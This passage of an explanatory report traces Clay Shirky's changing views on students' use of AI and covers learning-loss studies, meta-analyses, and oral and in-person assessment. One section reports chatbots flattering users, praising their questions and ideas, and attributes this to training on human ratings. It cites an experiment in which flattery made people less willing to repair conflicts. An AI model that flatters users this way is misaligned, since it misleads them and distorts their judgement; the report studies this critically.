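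Students may also ignore a good AI tutor. Nie and colleagues (2024) offered a language model with safeguards to people taking an online programming course, and few used it. The offer made people less likely to finish the course, according to Lehmann and colleagues, though the few who used the model scored better on the final exam.

Shirky's split between lazy and engaged use fits this pattern fairly well. The evidence is stronger for the harm from lazy use, which Bastani and colleagues produced in a randomized experiment and several other teams found signs of. The benefit of engaged use is less certain, because the clearest gains came from tools or rules that made students think, whereas Shirky's engaged students choose to. Researchers also can't fully separate the two uses from a record of messages, because, as Fan notes, a person can use hints passively or check a ready-made answer carefully.

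### What has changed since ChatGPT came out

Experiments don't show how students use AI when no researcher is involved, and students may not answer surveys truthfully. Kizilcec, Chirikov and Smirnov surveyed more than 95,000 students at twenty American research universities. According to Hendrick, 9% of all the students and more than a quarter of those who used AI daily admitted to using it to cheat. But in an earlier study of 70 undergraduates, Sina Rismanchian and colleagues found that more than half of those who had clearly used AI denied it.

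In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied students' behaviour using 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, an online maths program. They compared two types of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but a graph problem requires moving points and lines on the screen. If students were using AI, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems.

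Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell by 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among fifth-graders. In a separate college placement test, students also got faster at word problems, but only when they took the test unsupervised. If they had simply become more efficient, they should have been faster under supervision too.

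The researchers then analysed answers to questions that the placement test assigned at random. Under supervision, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. That would lower a student's chance of a correct answer from 60% to about 53%. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85%. Anyone who judged by the unsupervised tests would have concluded that students were getting much better at maths.

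The study times and the test results come from different groups of students, so they can't support Hendrick's claim that "those same students" who rushed their practice later did worse when tested. The researchers also never observed anyone using AI. The fall in performance under supervision is based on 6,698 answers and has a wide margin of error, from about 2% to 44%.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use can explain why the supervised and unsupervised results moved in opposite directions. That may be too strong, because the supervised fall could have a separate cause, even though the unsupervised rise is hard to explain without students using AI during the test. For instance, if students' reading had got worse, they would have more trouble with word problems than with graphs. The study is good evidence that students now do less of the work on problems AI can answer, but weaker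 evidence that they know less as a result.

### Why the combined studies look more favourable

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, often report large benefits from ChatGPT. One of the best known, by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan, combined 51 studies and reported "large positive" effects on student performance. The journal retracted it in April 2026 over concerns that its findings were unreliable, after other researchers had cited it hundreds of times, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

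Another meta-analysis, *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*, covers 69 studies and reports better academic performance, more motivation and less mental effort. A summary on a University of Maine site lists the reduced effort among the benefits, but it could be a problem if, as Shirky argues, effort is what produces learning.

The main difficulty is that performance can include work students did with ChatGPT's help. GPT Base would count as a success by that standard. Fan reports that reviewers who separate the types of outcome find a short-term boost and uncertain transfer to other tasks, and that only a small minority of studies offer strong evidence of cause and effect. In maths, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) estimate a more modest average benefit of 0.42 standard deviations, and they warn that studies with disappointing results have often gone unpublished.

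*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a recent meta-analysis, found that AI's effects did not differ significantly by subject, type of task, length of the study or method of measurement. But categories this broad can hide the difference between asking for a hint and asking for the answer.

### Do students notice?

After each exam in Turkey, Bastani and colleagues asked students how much they had learned and how well they had done. Students who had used GPT Base scored lower than those with books, but did not rate their learning or exam performance any lower. Students who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam, but their scores were about the same. Both groups were also willing to give up more exam time for AI help than the students with books were.

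These results agree with the overconfidence that Lehmann and colleagues measured, and with the older research in which a smooth lecture left students feeling that they had learned more. But the GPT Base students had never seen how they would have done with a textbook, and anyone would find it difficult to notice a loss of about five points out of 100. Missing that loss is a milder mistake than believing that you understand something you don't.

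Some students do notice. Two of Lehmann's participants wrote afterwards that they had learned nothing because they had relied too much on ChatGPT, much like the NYU senior who posted on Reddit. Lehmann and colleagues suspect that students ask for solutions mainly because of poor self-control, not because they think it will help them learn. Getting a solution brings immediate relief, while the benefit of working for it comes later. If that suspicion is right, correcting students' beliefs about their learning would leave most of the temptation in place.

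## How did Shirky's view change between 2023 and 2025, and what does he now propose?

Shirky's university has warned since January 2023 that good writing may reflect no effort by the student who hands it in. He still holds that view, but he no longer expects that explaining the difference between good and bad uses of AI will lead students to use it well. In August 2025 he proposed that colleges assess students in person, and he has since begun to worry about students' social skills as well as their thinking.

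### The early advice

NYU's provost's office sent out its first guidance on ChatGPT on 21 January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released it. According to WSN's *ChatGPT is here* (2023), the office told writing teachers they could no longer treat a well-written paragraph as "evidence of human effort". The guidance did not come from Shirky personally, but he chaired NYU's working group of 50 faculty and staff on ChatGPT, and the statement is an early version of his point about output and experience.

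The office gave instructors three choices: look for AI use in finished work, set assignments that are hard to complete with AI, or allow AI with restrictions. It also warned that detection software makes mistakes. Shirky told WSN that faculty would adapt partly through "a conversation with students class by class". In-person assessment was not one of the three choices, though a French course at NYU had already moved all its essays into class. A first-year student in the course said the change made the work harder.

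He still sounded hopeful that November. In a guest essay for WSN, he complained that the press treated plagiarism as the only possible use of AI, and said his conversations with students were full of "smart and engaged thinking" about its pros and cons. He asked students to tell NYU in confidence which tools and assignments worked, and predicted the transition would take "20 semesters, not two".

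Over the next year his office recommended that professors explain how effort leads to learning, and give students who handed in AI-written work a second chance instead of just a lower grade. Academica's *To combat AI, higher ed can draw on an older, more relational*, a summary of his later New York Times essay, lists other strategies that he says failed: encouraging engaged uses of AI, making assignments "AI-proof" and having students critique AI's answers. Most of this advice assumed that students who understood the harm would avoid it.

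Shirky dates his loss of confidence to a meeting at NYU's Abu Dhabi campus in autumn 2024. In *Students Hate Them. Universities Need Them* (2025), he recalls a philosophy professor telling him that he had talked with his students about how AI could interfere with their learning, and that it hadn't worked. Steven Krause, who teaches college writing, criticizes the story in *Enough With the Blue-books Already!* (2025) because Shirky says only that "several" students kept cheating, which could mean three of them or half the class. The complaint is reasonable, but Shirky was hearing similar things from other people. The hosts of the podcast *Reqless* billed their February 2025 episode with Shirky, an NYU vice provost, as partly about why the spread of AI was worrying professors and "the students themselves".

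### The spectrum mistake

Two months later, in the Chronicle, Shirky admitted to what he called a collective mistake. He and others working on AI in classrooms had believed that lazy and engaged uses were two ends of a spectrum. If that were true, teaching students engaged uses of AI would also reduce lazy ones.

Shirky now thinks helpful and harmful uses of AI are "independent options". A student can have AI quiz her for a biology exam and then have it write her history paper the same evening. An instructor who introduces AI for feedback on essays may add a good habit without removing a bad one. So universities have to both encourage helpful uses and discourage harmful ones, and Shirky thinks the second is harder. He hedges slightly in rejecting the spectrum idea, saying it is not true "or at least not true enough". A proper test of whether the uses are independent would be to teach engaged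 uses to some classes and not others, then compare how often students in each group avoided the work.

Accounts from professors and students changed Shirky's view. Professors who had followed his office's advice reported with "real distress" that it was not working as well as they had hoped. The professor who had reworded his assignments to defeat AI told Shirky that students accused him of interfering with their "learning styles", and that one asked for an extension because ChatGPT was down on the day the work was due. A colleague of Shirky's described students as "deeply conflicted", and one student told her that relying on AI had taken creativity away from them.

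These students mostly knew that they were learning less, so telling them again was unlikely to help. Shirky blames anxiety and lack of time for much of their behaviour. Jennifer Frederick, who runs Yale's teaching centre, told Shirky that students who use AI to save time create peer pressure on others to do the same. Another student of the professor with the reworded assignments defended some largely AI-written work by saying, "Everyone is doing it." If classmates do use AI, a student who refuses it spends more time on the work and may get no better grade. That is a reason to change the rules for the whole class instead of asking each student to resist.

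### Is the testimony biased?

Downes objects that observations based on talking with professors and students "are going to be biased in a certain direction", but he doesn't say which. Professors with a problem are more likely than contented ones to seek out the administrator responsible for AI, so their accounts probably make things look worse than they are. Students' accounts may make things look better. Shirky told WSN in October 2025 that the main thing NYU had learned from student feedback was that "students don't trust us". They were only moderately willing to disclose their use of AI, even when NYU promised they wouldn't get into trouble.

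The same kind of conversation encouraged Shirky in 2023 and alarmed him by 2025. A steady bias can't easily explain the difference, but the people he talked to may have changed. In the first year he may have met mostly students who were curious about AI, and later he was hearing from people who were stuck.

Surveys don't establish how common lazy use is. Greenwood (2026), in *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*, reports that 37% of students surveyed by Kizilcec and colleagues said they used generative AI at least monthly, about four times the share who admitted to using it to cheat. Some of the other monthly users may have skipped the thinking in ways their professors allow, which Shirky would call lazy but a student would not call cheating.

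An episode at Brown University is harder to explain away. After a shooting on campus, Roberto Serrano let students in his advanced mathematical economics class take a midterm at home for the first time. Svrluga (2026) reports in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* that the average score was 96, compared with averages from the 60s to the 80s in earlier years, and that nearly half the class got 100. Many students solved one of the problems by the same oddly convoluted method as ChatGPT. It is only one class, but it shows that a take-home exam can stop measuring anything useful even at a selective university.

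### The proposal to assess students in person

Shirky's New York Times essay of August 2025 calls for moving away from take-home assignments and towards "in-class blue book essays, oral examinations, required office hours" (quoted by Ma) and other ways for students to show what they know in real time. Blue books are thin paper booklets that American students use for handwritten exams. He rules out relying on detection software because it accuses too many innocent students. Some classrooms may also have to ban devices, since students have used chatbots to answer when a professor calls on them.

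He presents this as a return to an older practice. In the extract reprinted in the blog post *RETVRN* (2025), he writes that Oxford and Cambridge did not meaningfully adopt written exams until the 18th and 19th centuries, and that American colleges began to stress student compositions only when they copied German research universities in the 1870s. The take-home essay is therefore a fairly recent custom that colleges could drop. But he also says universities turned to writing partly because it let them teach more students. They still have those students, so his remedy is expensive.

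Shirky concedes that in-class conversation is a "nonstarter" in lectures with hundreds of students, and that timed tests may favour people who think quickly over people who think deeply.

Shirky had already used parts of the proposal in his own teaching. He banned laptops, tablets and phones from his classes in 2014. He also set the final paper for week 12 and then had students answer questions about it instead of presenting it. He told WSN that the resulting conversations were some of the greatest he had ever listened to.

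If learning comes from what students do and think, as Shirky argues, then replacing a three-week paper with a one-hour blue-book essay removes most of the thinking along with the cheating. Students may study more for an exam they can't fake, but they no longer practise building and revising a long argument. Krause makes a similar point when he calls timed writing bad teaching, because it leaves no room for revision or classmates' comments. A paper followed by questions keeps the long work and checks that the student did at least enough of it to explain it.

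Students can still use AI when assessment is in person. NYU gives all its students access to Google's Gemini and NotebookLM. Shirky told WSN that the university did so because students who could pay $20 a month had better AI than those who couldn't. This is consistent with treating lazy and engaged uses as separate problems, since access can support engaged uses while supervised assessment limits what students gain from lazy ones.

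### Gans, Krause and the cost of watching students

Gans thinks the proposal is "a terrible direction". He argues that exams reward cramming and that the pressure used to cause whole groups of students to do badly and drop out, which professors failed to notice because the system had worked for them. His main objection is that supervision raises the cost of every test, so professors will set fewer of them, even though students would learn more from being tested all the time. He also uses the "Shirky principle" against Shirky, citing the saying that institutions try to preserve the problem to which they are the solution.

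Gans would use AI to make testing almost free, so that students could retake a test or an oral exam until they knew the material. He once let students revise assignments for a better grade. He stopped because those who had done well the first time objected to others getting a second chance, and he regrets giving in.

Gans's plan has a gap, because a student taking an AI-run test alone can have another AI answer it. Gans hopes to make this too much trouble to be worth doing, but says the hope "may be fantasy". Until someone shows that this works, these tests are good for practice but poor evidence of what a student knows. Gans also treats Shirky's proposal as if it were only the old supervised exam, but Shirky's essay also lists oral exams and office hours, which can take place throughout a semester.

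The two plans can work together. Richard Borcherds, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at Berkeley, now gives credit for handing in homework on time and doesn't grade whether the answers are right. Greenwood reports him saying that grading for correctness gives students a huge incentive to use AI and "penalizes students for honesty". He admits that this is not a very good system, and a student can still get the credit by handing in a page of AI output. But students have less to gain by faking homework when correct answers earn no marks, especially if a supervised exam later depends on the same skills. Students could then use Gans's repeated tests for practice, and professors would need to supervise only the tests that count toward the grade.

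Gans also points out that professors judge the results of their own teaching, which he compares to making the defendant the judge. He would have someone independent do the judging. Shirky describes how the same conflict affects students. He told WSN that professors are "both coaches and referees", and that students who see a professor as a referee are less willing to talk honestly about how they use AI. More oral exams could make this worse, because students would spend more of their time with professors being tested.

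Krause points out that blue books are no use to many students because they take classes online, a problem neither of them addresses. By his figures, a little over half of college students take at least one class online and about a quarter take all their classes that way. He also thinks Shirky has given up too early on changing assignments. When Krause suspects that a student has used AI to cheat, he looks at the document's editing history, talks to the student and offers another chance. Nearly all of these students confess and go on to pass, though he knows that he only hears confessions from students he suspects. Professors at NYU also gave second chances and were disappointed. Class size may explain the difference. Krause says his classes already involve a lot of drafts and discussion, and he would like every class to have no more than 25 students.

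### Oral exams in 2026

Colleges have started to find out how much time oral assessment takes. *'You won't be able to AI your way through an oral exam'* (Gecker, 2026) describes how Chris Schaffer at Cornell has his 70 biomedical engineering students defend their written problem sets in 20-minute sessions, several times a semester. One round takes about 23 hours, which Schaffer shares with his teaching assistants, and they save some time because they no longer grade the written work. Another Cornell engineering professor gives each of 180 students a four-minute mock interview, which takes about 12 hours. At 20 minutes per student, a lecture class of 300 would take 100 hours.

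Emily Hammer at the University of Pennsylvania pairs oral exams with papers. She forbids AI on the papers and tells students she can't enforce the rule, but that defending a paper they didn't write will be very stressful. The head of Penn's teaching centre describes "a massive shift toward in-person assessments". Business schools are also bringing back oral defences, according to Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026).

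At NYU, Panos Ipeirotis has tried something close to what Gans wants. The final exam for his course on managing AI products is a conversation with a chatbot that speaks in a professor's cloned voice. Students log in from home whenever they like. The chatbot asks about their group project, follows up on their answers and gives hints when they get stuck. Ipeirotis grades the results separately with the help of AI. One student told Gecker that the conversation was choppy and that the chatbot asked several questions at once. As with Gans's plan, students could consult another AI during the exam, though a live conversation gives them less time to do so.

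Several of Schaffer's students said they were nervous at first but came to prefer the oral exam. One said having to admit out loud that she didn't know something made her realise she should study it. This suggests the exams can change how students prepare. But these are students' impressions, and the research on the feeling of learning is a reason to check them against test scores.

Examiners can misjudge students too. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, argues that universities that mark how smoothly students speak will penalise those who stammer. In the lecture experiments, a smooth speaker made students feel more confident about their own learning, and a professor could easily make a similar mistake about a student who speaks smoothly. After England's university regulator called for assessment that can withstand AI, Wright and Ji (2026),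 in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, warned that universities might reward "the gift of the gab" without teaching anyone to speak. Carolyn Aslan, who trains Cornell's faculty to give oral exams, recommends explaining the format in advance and starting with easy questions. She finds that a quiet student sometimes opens up when alone with an instructor.

Supervised written exams are no longer secure either, because students can now buy ordinary-looking calculators with cameras in them. An expert quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) called a New Zealand case "the tip of the iceberg" and said that banning the technology would not solve the problem. An examiner who sits across a table and bases each question on the last answer is probably harder to fool than someone watching a hall of 300 people. If so,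 cheating devices will push colleges towards oral exams, the most expensive item on Shirky's list.

### Flattery and emotional offloading

By October 2025, Shirky was describing the main problem as learning loss rather than cheating. One reason to describe it this way is that students don't see copying from AI as ordinary plagiarism. According to Academica's *Why treating generative AI as plagiarism is not accepted by students*, Shirky explains that plagiarism deceives the teacher and wrongs the person whose work was copied. AI text often has no single source, so students see copying it as a "victimless crime". The term "learning loss" makes it clear that students themselves are harmed.

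He also worried about flattery. Chatbots tell users that their questions are smart and their ideas are good, whereas a calculator, he told WSN, doesn't praise your maths when you type in seven times eight. In his Yale essay, Shirky attributes this to training, because companies adjust their models using people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer confident, flattering answers to accurate ones. An anxious student therefore gets both an acceptable paper and reassurance about it, which may be more tempting than the paper alone.

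In February 2026, Shirky extended the argument from coursework to social life. He defines emotional offloading as using AI "to reduce the energy required to navigate human interaction". His first example dates from 2023, when a colleague observing a friend's class noticed students typing her questions into ChatGPT and reading the answers aloud. He first took this for cognitive offloading, but he now thinks the students were also avoiding the risk of looking foolish in an unscripted conversation, which some students do even when nobody is grading them. Students at the University of Illinois who had cheated in a course later used AI to write their apologies.

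The reasoning is the same as in his argument about papers. People learn how to behave in a new role by trying, often badly, and someone who has AI polish a message gets the result without the practice. He says this worries him more than students who avoid writing their own history papers. The evidence for this concern is weaker, though. He cites an experiment by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon in which people who talked to a flattering AI became less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right, yet trusted that AI more. The experiment is good evidence that flattery can distort someone's judgement of a quarrel, but it doesn't show that people who use AI this way gradually lose their social skills.

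Some of his examples also look like engaged use. One teenager rehearsed a conversation with AI so she could say something difficult to a friend without sounding rude. If she then talked to the friend herself, she did the hard part. RNZ's *Using AI to avoid hard conversations* (2026) gives an example that fits his argument much better, which is having AI write a break-up text.

Shirky's remedy no longer depends on individual restraint. He expects people who refuse AI to have about as much influence as people who used to boast of not owning a television. He compares AI with smartphones, which society treated as a matter of willpower for almost two decades before schools began to ban them from classrooms. At that rate, he writes, collective responses to AI's effect on relationships would begin in the late 2030s. As one response, he suggests a more oral culture, with more live conversation at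 work and oral exams in college. An oral exam would test students' knowledge of the coursework and give those who use AI to avoid talking to professors some practice in doing so.

He is less consistent about the pace of change. In October 2025 he told WSN that people should stop treating AI as an "unprecedented meteor strike" and that universities had time to adapt. Four months later he wrote that AI had been "a meteor strike" on the rules for academic integrity. In the Yale essay he says he has never seen people adopt anything so quickly. He could reconcile these statements by saying that students changed in months and universities will take years, which is roughly what he predicted in 2023.

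In May 2026 he joined Frederick and a current undergraduate at a Yale event for his former classmates, Yale University's *AI and Higher Education* (2026), subtitled "The Case for Optimism". The subtitle doesn't necessarily mean that he had changed his mind again, since he had ended his call for blue books by predicting that AI would not flatten colleges any more than radio, television or free online courses had. Krause quotes that prediction and wants to believe it. Shirky's optimism has shifted since 2023 from the choices students would make to colleges' ability to change what they require.
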